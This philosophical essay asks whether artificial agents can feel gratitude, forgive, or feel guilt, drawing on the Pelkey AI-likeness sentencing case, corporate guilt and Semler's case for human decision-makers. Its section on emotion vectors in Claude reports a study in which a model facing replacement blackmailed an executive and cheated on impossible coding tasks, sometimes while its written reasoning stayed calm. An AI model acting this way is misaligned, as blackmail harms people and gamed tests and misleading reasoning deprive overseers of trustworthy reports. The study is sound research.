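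One reply is that a dying patient could be grateful to the engineers who built his artificial nurse, just as people are grateful to blood donors they will never meet. However, the engineers may have worked only for their salaries, and even if they hoped to help the dying, they weren't thinking of him.

Similarly, a teacher might give a shy girl a part in the school play, hoping it will do her good. Twenty years later she is an actor and more grateful than she was at the time. *Gratitude's Fitting Growth* explains how her increased gratitude can be fitting, because a benevolent hope can cover good outcomes that the benefactor neither foresaw nor intended. The designers of an artificial tutor might have had hopes for its pupils in general, but they would have had none for her in particular.

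A different reply is that many people would rather not have anyone to be grateful to. A woman who needs help to use the toilet several times a day can't do much in return, and may be tired of saying thank you. Other people don't want to be indebted to a particular benefactor. The philosopher A. John Simmons thinks a son who doesn't want his once-abusive father to pay for college would owe him no gratitude for doing so, though others think he would, especially if he accepted the money. The son could take the same amount from an automated scholarship fund without having to wonder whether he owed any gratitude. A machine has no goodwill to repay, which is an advantage for people in these positions, so the person who needs the help should usually decide whether a human provides it.

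People do thank machines, but research on how they talk to AI systems is more about politeness than gratitude. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Lazebnik and colleagues, who found that people become less polite as a conversation goes on, and that this happens faster with an AI system than with another person. An earlier study by Lumer and Buschmeier found that people soften what they say for human partners and are more direct and commanding with AI. This suggests that much of the thanking is habit. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) allows that even rote apologies may have some social value as rituals of politeness, and the same could be true of rote thanks.

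Some people may nevertheless feel real gratitude to a machine. Cross (2015) argues in *Can Morality Be Computed?* that once we feel gratitude or resentment towards machines, we already see them as morally responsible. But we could be mistaken, just as the prospector would be if he thought his mountain had done him a favour.

### Forgiving without resentment

Forgiving someone means giving up resentment, as Strawson said, but not the belief that they did wrong. A woman who finds out that her colleague never meant to insult her may stop resenting him, but she hasn't forgiven him, because there was nothing to forgive. If he did mean to insult her and she forgets it, she hasn't forgiven him either.

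An agent that has never resented anything seems unable to forgive, just as a lifelong teetotaller can't give up drink. It might say "I forgive you", and people sometimes say this while they are still resentful. Charles Griswold, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, thinks they can be sincere if they are committing themselves to getting rid of the resentment. An agent with no resentment can't make that commitment because it has none to get rid of.

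An artificial decision-maker might have functional resentment, however. Suppose a nurse lies to an artificial doctor about a dose she gave. For months, the doctor double-checks everything she reports, brings up the lie whenever she asks for a favour, and opposes her promotion. If she admits the lie and the doctor stops treating her this way, she gets much of what people want from forgiveness. Whether the doctor has forgiven her also depends on whether she wronged it. If the doctor isn't a moral patient, she wronged only the person who got the dose, and only that person can forgive her.

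Forgiving an artificial doctor raises fewer difficulties. A family that resents it for a careless mistake can give up the resentment, and the doctor can meet Strawson's condition by repudiating the disregard it showed. But a human doctor who has felt guilty for months may be enormously relieved when the family forgives her, whereas forgiving an artificial one would make only the family feel better.

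### Christopher Pelkey's likeness

In May 2025 an Arizona court watched a video in which an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey spoke of forgiveness to Gabriel Horcasitas, the man who had killed him. Horcasitas had shot Pelkey, who was 37, at a red light in Chandler in November 2021, after Pelkey, unarmed, got out of his truck and walked towards Horcasitas's vehicle. A jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

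Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had collected 48 statements for the sentencing from people who knew him, but had trouble writing her own. Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, reports that Wales didn't want to tell Horcasitas she forgave him, because she didn't ("I'm not there yet"), but she could imagine her brother saying it. She wrote a script for him, and her husband and a business partner used several AI tools to make the video from the script, a photograph from the funeral and about four and a half minutes of footage. They edited out the sunglasses on his hat, trimmed his beard and added a laugh.

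The video was the family's last statement. The likeness says it is an AI recreation and thanks the people who came. It then tells Horcasitas that they could probably have been friends in another life, and that it believes in forgiveness "and in God who forgives".

The judge, Todd Lang, said he loved the video. He told the family that although they had demanded the maximum sentence, they had let Pelkey "speak from his heart, as you saw it", and that he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for the maximum. According to the ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*, he also said the video felt genuine and Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected the character he had heard about that day. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter; prosecutors had asked for nine. ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence* describes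 ten and a half years as the presumptive term, the law's normal starting point, although some reports called it the maximum.

Horcasitas appealed, and CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports both sides' arguments. His lawyer, Kristen Reller, said that the video didn't disclose who had written the words, that nothing showed they were Pelkey's views, and that the video made the words seem more authentic than if a relative had read them aloud. Prosecutors replied that Lang hadn't taken the video into account when setting the sentence, and the family's lawyers said that nothing in it was inflammatory.

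On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, explains that the judges objected to the artificial part of the video, but not to the real footage of Pelkey, because it presented what his sister imagined as though it came directly from him. They thought that labelling it as AI didn't solve this problem. They couldn't tell exactly how the video affected the sentence, but they found that Lang had relied on it and that this made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, reports that they compared it with an earlier murder case, in which the judge had seen photographs of a dead police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to being unfair, but they at least showed something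 that had happened.

It seems that nobody in this case forgave Horcasitas. Wales said that she hadn't. Pelkey believed in forgiveness, but he died without a chance to decide whether to forgive this. The likeness had no resentment to give up, and Horcasitas had done nothing to it. Feelings would not have changed that, because it still wouldn't have been the man he shot. The court heard Wales's opinion that her brother would have forgiven his killer, and she may be right, since she knew him well.

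The forgiveness may even have lengthened the sentence of the man it was meant for. Lang treated it as evidence of Pelkey's character, and a judge who thinks better of a victim may punish the killer more severely. But the family had also asked for the maximum, so the longer sentence may have had nothing to do with the video.

KJZZ's *AI video of his victim played during trial* (2026) reports that prosecutors were appealing to the Arizona Supreme Court by 30 October. If the ruling stands, Lang will sentence Horcasitas again. Wales told Gault that she would give her own statement at the resentencing and was prepared to read out the words she had written for her brother.

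## Guilt and anger without experience: corporations and language models

An artificial doctor could have functional guilt, meaning that a mistake might lead it to apologise, compensate the patient's family and change its practice, whether or not it felt anything. The most detailed philosophical accounts of such guilt concern companies. Companies apologise, pay damages and denounce their rivals, though most people suppose that they feel nothing.

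### Acme and the river

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that a company can have guilt and indignation of its own. They describe each attitude by its causes and effects, argue that moral agency requires only a state with those causes and effects, and then show how a company could have such a state. They argue the same way about beliefs and desires, which are an easier place to start.

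Their example is Acme, an imaginary manufacturer of industrial chemicals that wants to make a profit and to be environmentally responsible. When Acme's directors vote on whether to make steel additives, they are supposed to reason from Acme's aims rather than their own. A director who loves the local river may still vote to put profit first, because Acme has always given profit more weight. The staff then carry out the decision whatever they think of it. So Acme can have a goal that nobody who works there shares, and that goal guides Acme's actions much as a desire guides a person's.

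Guilt looks harder, because people think of it as a feeling. To explain what a moral agent would lack without it, Björnsson and Hess use the philosopher Paul Russell's comparison between people who have no moral emotions and people who can't feel fear. Someone without fear may know that the ice is thin, but the knowledge doesn't hold her attention or stop her. Someone without guilt may likewise know that she has wronged a friend and do nothing about it unless she expects trouble. On this view, guilt matters because it keeps her attention on the wrong and gives her a motive beyond self-protection to put it right. Björnsson and Hess call a state that does both a "moral equivalent" of guilt, and their argument doesn't depend on whether it is strictly guilt.

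Acme's new production line is making a lot of money when a competitor, B-Corp, publishes a detailed accusation that the line has polluted the river beside Acme's plant. A hasty investigation suggests that B-Corp is right, and Acme reacts with guilt. A more thorough investigation finds that the pollution came from B-Corp's own plant and that B-Corp probably accused Acme to save itself, and Acme's guilt gives way to indignation.

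| Feature of the attitude | Acme's guilt | Acme's indignation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about who is to blame | The board adopts the position that Acme is responsible | Acme takes the position that B-Corp caused the pollution and tried to pin it on Acme |
| Attention to the wrong | Acme hires a consultant to find out what went wrong | Acme publishes the results of its investigation |
| Anger | Acme reprimands the managers behind the new line | Several departments consider ways to retaliate |
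| Bearing towards others | Acme becomes cooperative to the point of obsequiousness | Acme withdraws its apologies |
| What the attitude presses for | Acme gives money to environmental causes, prepares to clean up the river and changes its ways | The proposals get harsher as B-Corp denies responsibility, though an admission would tend to soften them |

Nobody at Acme has to feel guilty for this to happen. The staff may think the accusation is mistaken and still write the apologies and pay for the river survey. Others may become more careful with solvents after the outcry without deciding to, and the habit spreads if their managers tolerate it.

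Acme's apology and donations might just be public relations. Björnsson and Hess reply that Acme may have adopted its policy of owning up partly to protect its image, but that once the policy is in place, the finding that Acme is responsible is enough to trigger the apology. Human guilt may similarly have evolved because it kept people in good standing with their neighbours, but a man who apologises to his neighbour is usually just sorry for what he did. This is a fair reply, though Acme isn't the best illustration of it, since it acts only after a public accusation and makes sure that people hear about its donations. A company that found a leak nobody else knew about and paid to clean it up would be a more convincing case.

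The claim is also conditional. Björnsson and Hess say that if this kind of argument shows that companies have the equivalents of beliefs and desires, it also shows that they can have the equivalents of guilt and indignation. They also assume that some real companies work roughly as Acme does. Someone who finds a guilty company absurd can conclude instead that companies never had beliefs. But accepting the beliefs while rejecting the guilt is hard to defend without explaining what the feeling adds.

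Acme can hire people who have feelings and are good at noticing when it is about to wrong somebody. An artificial doctor has no staff of its own, so it would need to have learned the same sensitivity from what people say and write.

### What victims want besides repair

Semler agrees that companies and artificial agents could perform all the functions people want guilt to perform, but denies that people want only these functions from guilt. In Semler's example, a company spills oil into the ocean because of the way it is organised, and no individual is to blame. A government can fine the company and make it pay for the damage, and the company can review its safety procedures. Semler thinks people also want someone to feel bad about what happened, and that a company can't give them this.

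Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, discusses the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In April 2010 an explosion on the BP rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers, and oil leaked into the sea for nearly three months. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and has paid more than $42 billion in criminal and civil costs. Shoemaker, who lived in New Orleans at the time, recalls that everyone was angry but nobody could find the right target. Some people boycotted BP's petrol stations, but BP had sold them years before, and they belonged to small independent owners.

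Shoemaker infers the purpose of angry blame from what ends it. In psychological studies, sincere remorse predicts forgiveness far better than anything else a wrongdoer offers, including compensation and promises to change. Shoemaker understands remorse as repeatedly and painfully recognizing what you did to someone, seen from their side. He grants that a company could have an equivalent of guilt, because guilt mainly moves people to repair things. But remorse has no practical purpose, so he thinks nothing a company does could take its place. Companies therefore seem to deserve blame and yet to be incapable of the remorse that angry blame is meant to elicit. Shoemaker's solution to this paradox is to distinguish several kinds of responsibility.

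The BP case mixes two separate problems, that BP feels no remorse and that it is hard to find. An artificial doctor that had spoken to the family every day for a month would be easy to find, and they could shout at it. The studies of forgiveness don't settle much either, because their subjects are people, in whom being sorry and acting sorry usually go together. Shoemaker's better evidence is that victims take back their forgiveness when they learn that someone faked his remorse. But a faker has lied to them and doesn't care what he did. An artificial doctor would have done nothing like that if it had told the family plainly that it had no feelings, and then spent months putting right what it could.

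LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, describes an apology in which feeling plainly mattered to the victim. In 1944 and 1945, Mitsubishi forced James Murphy and several hundred other American prisoners of war to work in a copper mine, where they had two hours of heat a day and many died of pneumonia. In 2009, Murphy walked out when Japan's ambassador offered a general apology to prisoners and others who had suffered in the war. In 2015, seven Mitsubishi executives met him in Los Angeles to apologise. One listed what the company had done to the prisoners and spoke of the pain he felt on learning of it, and all seven bowed. Murphy said afterwards that he hadn't expected so much feeling. LeBar concludes that feeling mattered between Mitsubishi and Murphy, although it can't matter to Mitsubishi, which has none, and that nobody has yet explained what a company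 could offer in place of feeling.

The second apology was also better because it was addressed to Murphy and his fellow prisoners in particular and came from the company that had mistreated them. The executives presumably had no part in running a mine seventy years earlier, so they were sorry for something other people had done in the company's name. If that was good enough for Murphy, a hospital whose artificial doctor had harmed a family could send them people who were truly sorry. The family might still want remorse from whoever made the decision, but Murphy's case suggests that remorse from someone else can matter a good deal.

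LeBar also doubts that a company could be indignant on behalf of strangers, as people are when they read about a dictator's crimes. This seems a smaller problem. If Acme's policy were to drop any supplier that mistreated its workers, even when no customer would find out, Acme would have a fair equivalent of that indignation.

Björnsson and Hess anticipate the objection that guilt has to hurt. They suggest that angry people want a wrongdoer to be in pain because pain is disruptive and the wrongdoer would rather avoid it. They suggest that a guilty company goes through something similar, because Acme's new values clash with plans and habits built on its old ones, and it is motivated to end the conflict. But if this conflict is bad for Acme, then things can go badly for Acme, and it becomes hard to deny that people can wrong it. If the conflict isn't bad for Acme, the people who live by the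 river have little reason to find it satisfying.

In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation* (2021), Amy Sepinwall of the Wharton School says that criminal law aims partly to make offenders recognise emotionally what they did, and to give everyone else an outlet for their indignation. A company can't take in anybody's anger, so on this view it is the wrong sort of thing to prosecute. She still wants companies held to account. Because a company isn't a moral person, she thinks the law could penalise it merely to deter, which would be unjust to a human being who wasn't guilty. She would also restrict companies' influence on elections, since voters need to imagine what other people's lives feel like, and would let companies advise but not sway the result. Someone could make the same argument about artificial agents in public office.

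*Zombies Incorporated* goes further and denies that companies are agents of the ordinary kind. It argues that we owe a certain kind of moral concern to any agent with a psychology like ours, and that we don't owe this concern to companies, so they aren't agents of that sort. It explains this by their lack of experiences, and calls them "zombie agents" that only mimic real ones. It still recommends blaming companies when this is useful, partly as a bluff, because blame may make them behave better.

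The argument shows at most that companies aren't agents like us. Semler could agree, since Semler's artificial doctor is an agent that nobody can wrong. The recommendation is close to Björnsson and Hess's own claim that public anger can push a company into building the procedures that make it capable of guilt. But anger works on a company partly because the people inside it dislike being shouted at.

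### Emotion vectors in Claude

Until recently, nobody could say much about whether a language model's apology had anything like guilt behind it or was just a likely string of words. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published evidence that emotion words correspond to something inside the model that affects what it does. Their paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the company's leading models.

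When a language model processes text, each word or part of a word produces a pattern of activity in the network, which researchers can record as a long list of numbers. The team chose 171 emotion words, including "guilty", "remorseful", "resentful", "indignant" and "grateful", and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each one about a character who felt that way, without using the word. They averaged the network's activity over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that turned up in unemotional text. They call the result an *emotion vector*, a direction in the network's activity that goes with that emotion.

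The vectors respond to meaning as well as to vocabulary. In otherwise identical messages from a user who felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, the "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. The team also tested a message written to suggest the user's guilt, not Claude's, in which the user had forgotten their mother's birthday and gone to a party. Claude also uses the same vectors for characters in stories and for the assistant it plays.

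To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers *steered* the model by adding a vector to its activity or subtracting it. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final one too often recognised the test. The early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering it somewhat towards desperation raised the rate to 72%, and steering it towards calm reduced the rate to zero. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers strongly suppressed desperation and in about 70% when they strongly increased it.

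A little anger made blackmail more common, but a lot made the model tell the whole company about the affair, losing its only leverage. Björnsson and Hess require indignation to be at least partly non-strategic, and this outburst was, but the researchers had induced the anger. Claude's unprompted reactions are closer to what the philosophers have in mind. When someone asked it for ways to get poorer young players to spend more on a mobile game, the "angry" vector was active while Claude worked out whom this would harm, and became less active after it had refused. That looks rather like the indignation on behalf of strangers that LeBar couldn't imagine in a company, although one example can't show that the anger caused the refusal.

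Sofroniew and colleagues speak of "functional emotions" and say explicitly that these don't imply experience. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross object that the states aren't even functional emotions. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and it lasts until the danger has passed. In their view, the vectors only change what the model writes, as any other feature of the context would. They don't think emotion requires a body, or even conscious feeling. They think a crowd can be collectively afraid, because its attention and decisions change together and stay changed while the threat lasts.

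Their standard is a good one, but they apply it too quickly. They say that a language model's attention doesn't narrow, but they infer this from the network's fixed design rather than from any measurement. In networks of this type, the weight the model gives to each earlier word depends on the text, so an emotion vector could well affect it. Researchers could test whether it does.

The point about duration is stronger. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. They found no convincing evidence of a lasting record of how a character felt that persisted when the emotion wasn't showing. They point out that a language model may not have to hold on to an emotion as a brain does, because it can look back over the conversation and recover the emotion when needed. But duration matters a great deal to guilt. A man who snapped at a colleague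 in the morning watches his tone for the rest of the week, whereas a chatbot that apologises on Monday may start Tuesday's conversation with no record of it.

These experiments also do not show that a guilty model tries to make amends. They mainly tested for blackmail, cheating and flattery. By Björnsson and Hess's list, a chatbot without lasting memory or resources of its own can do much less than Acme, which can pay for the damage to the river and rebuild the production line. The chatbot can say that it was at fault and correct its current answer, but its developer has to change whatever caused the mistake. An artificial agent with a lasting memory, a budget and some control over its own procedures could do much more of what guilt leads people to do.

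In one run of the desperation experiment, the added desperation made Claude cheat while its written reasoning stayed calm. If a state can affect what a model does without showing in its words, a model may also make a tearful apology with little corresponding internal state.

### Whether artificial agents feel nothing

Semler assumes that the artificial doctor has no experiences. This is reasonable in a thought experiment, but philosophers and scientists dispute whether it is true of any real machine. Some think experience depends on how a system organises information, so a machine could have it, though they disagree about whether today's language models are organised in the right way. Others think experience depends on being alive, and that no program running on ordinary chips will ever feel anything. Agnostics think nobody can yet know. Sofroniew and colleagues leave the question open, and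 according to *Zombies Incorporated*, a few philosophers now allow that even companies might have experiences.

The first of these views is a problem for the comparison between the two doctors, which requires them to function alike. If experience comes from the right organisation, a machine that functions so much like a human probably does feel. Someone who holds this view can accept everything Semler says about the value of felt guilt and still deny that the artificial doctor lacks it. A much cruder machine more plausibly feels nothing, but it also lacks too much of the function to be used in the comparison.

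Uncertainty about whether a machine can feel guilt weakens the reason for preferring a human but does not remove it. Suppose a family thinks there is one chance in five that the artificial doctor can feel guilt. On a simple calculation, the human doctor's advantage in being able to feel guilt shrinks by a fifth. It probably shrinks by less, because the family wants to be able to tell that the death weighs on somebody. They can misread a human doctor too, but they know that humans can feel guilt, and they have a lifetime's practice reading faces. With a machine they would have to rely mostly on what it said, and language models learn to talk from people who do have feelings, so they may express guilt whether or not they feel it. Semler makes a similar point about friendship, arguing that people can go by one another's behaviour because they already know that other people are conscious.

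Someone who is unsure whether machines can feel can still prefer the human doctor, but has more reason to doubt another of Semler's conclusions. Semler reasons that if nobody can wrong an artificial agent, people may destroy or reprogram it whenever it misbehaves, and may even punish it for things it hasn't done if that gets good results. Even a modest chance that the agent can suffer makes this reckless, and more so if the system runs as thousands of copies, all of which might be suffering.

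Engineers might one day try to remove the human doctor's advantage by building a machine that really did feel guilty. It would give the family the remorse that an unfeeling machine can't. But guilt hurts, and on the usual view a being that can suffer can also be wronged, so the machine would no longer be a tool that its designers could use as they like.

Björnsson and Hess deny that every moral agent is also a moral patient, and they raise the question about artificial intelligence without answering it. They can hold this position because the guilt they describe doesn't have to be felt. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a machine built to feel guilt.

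Employing a machine that can suffer guilt as a doctor may wrong it, even though nobody thinks hospitals wrong their human doctors, who can suffer guilt too. A human doctor chose the work, gets paid for it and can leave, and her capacity for guilt is part of a life she has for its own sake. The machine would have that capacity because its makers thought its remorse would comfort other people, and it might have no say in whether to go on practising after a death. If its makers gave it wages, time off and the right to resign, they would answer much of the objection, but they would also give up most of what makes an artificial doctor cheaper and more convenient than a human one.

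## The argument for preferring a human decision-maker

Indifference, as Semler words it, is the principle that there is never any reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one for making a moral decision. A single decision where there is even a slight reason to prefer the conscious agent would refute it, so it isn't very hard to show that Indifference is false. It is harder to say which decisions call for a conscious agent and how strong the reason is.

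Semler replaces Indifference with a narrower principle, that we should be indifferent when moral agency is all that matters. Hardly anyone could object to this, because it leaves open what else might matter. Semler works that out by comparing two jobs.

### The mechanic and the commander

Mel's car has broken down, and she asks the mechanic to move her up the queue because her cat is ill at home. The mechanic has to weigh this against the claims of the other customers. Semler thinks Mel is owed a fair hearing and someone who is responsible if the mechanic's decisions go badly for her. An artificial mechanic that was a genuine moral agent could give her both, and could consider how worried she is. So there seems to be no reason to prefer a human, although Semler admits that a chat with one might matter if Mel speaks to nobody else that day.

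Eleanor is a front-line soldier, and her commander has to decide whether to send her on an operation that may kill her. An artificial commander could consider everything relevant, but Semler thinks it still matters who makes the decision. Soldiers in a unit need to trust one another and to feel that they are in it together. We expect a commander to feel the weight of his decision and to live with what follows. If he wrongly sends Eleanor into a dangerous battle with no reinforcements, he should at least feel bad about it, and reprogramming the commander to do better next time wouldn't be enough.

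The two cases differ in both the kind of job and how much is at stake. Suppose the mechanic skimps on Mel's brakes to get to the next customer, and her daughter dies in the resulting crash. Mel would want him to feel terrible, just as Eleanor's parents would want the commander to. If an artificial mechanic is acceptable only because mechanics' mistakes are usually small, then the same reason to prefer a human applies to both jobs, but is weaker for mechanics.

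Doctors fall somewhere in between. They decide who gets scarce treatment, how seriously to take a complaint of pain, and whether to try to change the mind of a patient who refuses a drug. Semler finds it plausible that we should be indifferent about whether a human or an AI carries out a screening or a single appointment. But a patient in long-term treatment may want a doctor who feels the gravity of her situation, even if the advice would be the same, and who would be affected by her anger if the treatment failed. Semler is open to the answer depending partly on what the patient cares about.

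### Two asymmetries

Semler explains these judgments with two differences between human and artificial moral agents. The *moral status asymmetry* is that human agents are also moral patients, whereas artificial ones are not. The *affective asymmetry* is that humans feel their emotions, whereas artificial agents have at most functional or behavioural equivalents. Both come from the artificial agent's lack of consciousness, but the moral status asymmetry also depends on the assumption that only conscious beings can be moral patients. Semler doesn't defend that assumption, and some philosophers reject it, but the affective asymmetry doesn't depend on it.

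Because of the difference in moral status, an artificial agent would have duties to people, but they would have none to it. Semler infers that it would have to sacrifice itself to save a person from even a minor violation of her rights, because it has no interests to set against hers. Eleanor might find this reassuring, since a human commander might send her out to protect himself or to win a promotion, but an artificial one would have no such interests.

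The affective asymmetry extends to empathy. *Cognitive empathy* is knowing how other people feel, and *affective empathy* is feeling it with them. An artificial agent could know that breaking a promise would upset someone, and count that as a reason to keep the promise, without feeling upset too. Semler doesn't think lacking affective empathy makes it a worse moral agent, so the argument can't be that feeling helps the human commander decide well.

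### What relationships require

Semler concludes that people can't have certain relationships with an artificial agent, partly because the two sides would be unequal. Unequal parties can still have relationships, but the inequality affects which kinds are possible. For example, a parent may take away a child's phone, but not the other way around.

Other relationships require both sides to feel something. Semler imagines that Bert has only pretended to love Ernie. When Ernie finds out, he should conclude that the relationship was never what he thought. Semler says much the same about people who love their Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion. Many of them know it feels nothing. Their love may be sincere and may do them good, but Semler compares the relationship to a one-sided attachment to a celebrity.

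Bert is an unfair comparison for an honest machine, because he deceives Ernie and doesn't care about him. An artificial agent could say openly that it has no feelings and still give Ernie's interests great weight. *Artificial Persons* (2026) defends a similar view, using John Rawls's idea of the capacity for a conception of the good, which includes attachments to people and loyalty to groups. The paper argues that an AI system could exercise this capacity, whether or not it feels anything, if it counts other people's well-being as valuable for its own sake. An artificial commander could be loyal to Eleanor in this sense. It couldn't be her friend if friendship has to be felt, but soldiers don't generally need to be friends with their commanders, and many armies discourage such friendships.

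Being "in it together" requires more than loyalty, but it seems to depend on shared danger at least as much as on shared feeling. A human commander who gives orders from a bunker hundreds of miles away isn't in it with Eleanor, however fond of her he is, and neither would an artificial commander be, even at the front, if nobody could harm it. The relationship therefore gives Eleanor a reason to want a commander who has something to lose, and only some human commanders do.

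The long-term patient has a better claim to need a doctor who has feelings about her. She may see the same doctor every month for years and tell him things she tells nobody else. She may want him to be glad when she recovers, just as a dying man may want his nurse to be sorry to lose him, and a doctor can be loyal to her without feeling glad.

### The argument from responsibility

Semler's other reason for preferring a human comes from the practice of holding people responsible. The argument goes roughly like this:

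1. For some decisions, it matters that whoever makes them can feel guilty if they decide wrongly.
2. Guilt of the kind that matters has to be felt.
3. Artificial moral agents feel nothing, but human beings can usually feel guilty.
4. So if an artificial agent makes one of these decisions wrongly, something that matters will be missing (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. If two agents would decide equally well, but only one of them could provide something that matters if the decision turned out to be wrong, that is a reason to choose that one.
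6. So there is a reason to prefer a human for these decisions (from 4 and 5).

The first premise needs more support than the fact that people want wrongdoers to feel guilty, because angry people also want scapegoats, and that is no reason to provide them. Semler connects the premise with Danaher's retribution gap, but the premise doesn't depend on retribution. Eleanor's parents can want her death to trouble the commander simply because they want her to have mattered to him.

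The second premise makes the reason weaker than it first appears. An artificial doctor with functional guilt wouldn't act as if a patient's death didn't matter, so whatever the human's guilt adds has to come from the feeling alone. The reason seems stronger when we imagine an artificial doctor without functional guilt.

The third premise is true of Semler's artificial agent by definition, but it may not be true of real machines. It is true of most human beings but not all, which raises a problem about those who feel no guilt.

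The fifth premise lets what people want after a failure affect who should decide beforehand. People often reason this way, though the premise may seem the strangest. A homeowner choosing between two equally good builders will hire the one with insurance, even though the insurance is useful only if the roof leaks. The homeowner will also give the insurance less weight if a leak is very unlikely. If a doctor makes a serious mistake with one patient in a thousand, her capacity for guilt makes no difference to the other 999, so even a small advantage in accuracy could outweigh it.

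Guilt is also less dependable than insurance. The doctor may hide it on her lawyer's advice, or persuade herself that the mistake was someone else's. And a patient who dies can't receive an apology, so a patient who chooses a human doctor for this reason does it mostly for her family.

### Decisions that do harm even when they are right

Semler's remark that a commander should feel the weight of the decision suggests a stronger version of the argument. Suppose the operation was necessary, the commander chose the right person for it, and Eleanor was killed. He has nothing to feel guilty about, but if he slept soundly that night and never thought of her again, most people would think something was wrong with him. They expect him to feel something closer to the regret of Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child through no fault of his own, though, unlike the driver, the commander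 knowingly put Eleanor in danger.

The first premise can therefore drop the condition that the decision was wrong and become the claim that when someone knowingly risks or sacrifices another person, it matters that they can feel what they have done. The worry about failures then becomes much less important, because even a careful commander who rarely makes a mistake may have to order people into danger every week.

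This version also explains the difference between the mechanic and the commander better than the size of the possible harm does. A commander, unlike a mechanic, may send people to their deaths even when he does his job well. Some doctors' decisions are more like the commander's. A doctor who has one ventilator and two patients who both need it will lose one of them even if she chooses perfectly.

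Even if the feeling doesn't change the decision or bring Eleanor home, she may want her death, if it comes, to be a loss to the person who gave the order. An artificial commander would count her death as a serious harm, and might refuse to risk it for anything less than a vital objective, but it wouldn't mind that she had died. Soldiers will disagree about how much this difference matters. Some would gladly accept a commander who didn't mind their deaths if it was a little less likely to get them killed.

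Semler's judgment about screening suggests that a doctor's capacity to feel guilt after a mistake is not a major reason to prefer a human. A missed tumour can kill a patient just as a mistake in long-term treatment can, and her family would be just as angry, so if guilt mattered a great deal, it should matter in screening too. Long-term treatment differs mainly in that the patient has a relationship with her doctor, and that relationship probably explains most of the preference for a human there.

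But it can't explain the whole preference for a human commander. A staff officer who has never met Eleanor might pick her unit from a list. They have no personal relationship, and she may never learn his name. It still seems that he should feel something when he sends the unit out, and that something would be missing if he couldn't.

### The guiltless surgeon

A human surgeon might be excellent at his job but unable to feel guilt, perhaps because of a brain injury. Because he is conscious, he is among the decision-makers that Indifference favours. But Semler's argument from responsibility gives a patient the same reason to prefer another surgeon to him as to prefer a human to an artificial surgeon. Consciousness matters in that argument only because it is required for guilt, which he cannot feel.

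Hospitals don't ask surgeons to prove that they can feel guilty, probably because the test would be intrusive and because turning away a good surgeon over an injury would be unfair to him. The lack of a test is therefore weak evidence that nobody thinks the capacity for guilt matters. If Semler is right about moral status, nobody can be unfair to an artificial surgeon, so a hospital may turn it away for a reason too weak to justify turning away a person.

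The guiltless surgeon also helps to answer the charge of speciesism, or prejudice in favour of one's own species. Semler denies the charge because the reason for preferring a human concerns what an agent can feel and take part in. That reason would favour a Martian who could feel guilty over a human who couldn't, and it would disappear if engineers built a machine that felt as people do. Anyone who still insisted on a human then would need a different argument, or would be showing speciesism.

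### A human who stands in for the machine

A hospital might try to get the benefits of both by letting the artificial doctor decide and having a human answer for the decision. Semler notes that executives sometimes take responsibility for what their company did, so that people have an individual to blame. The senior doctor who put the artificial one on the ward could apologise to the family, as the Mitsubishi executives did to James Murphy.

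However, she can properly feel guilty only about what she did, which was to put the artificial doctor in charge. If it was as good as any human doctor, that decision was reasonable and she has nothing to feel guilty about. She can be sad about the death and regret her part in it, but the family wanted someone to feel guilty about the fatal dose. It would be unfair to blame her for a dose she neither chose nor could have stopped. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

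The arrangement works better if the human actually decides. An artificial adviser could recommend sending Eleanor's unit, and a human commander could study the recommendation, think about the people in the unit and give the order. He would then have made the decision and could feel its weight. Semler's argument doesn't count against using an adviser like this. But if he approves every recommendation without reading it, the machine is really deciding and his approval adds very little.

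### When the machine is not a moral agent

People who object to machines making moral decisions often have other reasons. One is that machines decide worse than people, through bias or error. This can be a very strong reason, but it no longer applies if the machines improve. Another is that present AI systems aren't moral agents, and Semler has a separate argument about those systems.

In Semler's example, an executive called Camilla has to dismiss one of two employees. One choice is right, but she is too busy to work out which, and company policy lets her delegate the decision. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager, or use an AI system that is just as reliable as the assistant and offers equally good reasons. Tossing a coin is obviously a bad choice. Semler thinks using the AI system is wrong too, because it has no beliefs, desires or intentions and would only produce an output,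 whereas the assistant would perform a moral action.

The system picks Fabiana, but she believes it should have picked her colleague. If the assistant had made that mistake, she could have accused him of wronging her and demanded an apology. She has no such complaint against the system, just as a man knocked over by the wind has no complaint against it. Semler argues that this is a loss, even though being harmed without being wronged might seem better than suffering both. If nobody ever made promises, nobody would break one, but people would lose something valuable. Similarly, if whatever decides about Fabiana cannot violate her right to a fair decision, it cannot respect that right either.

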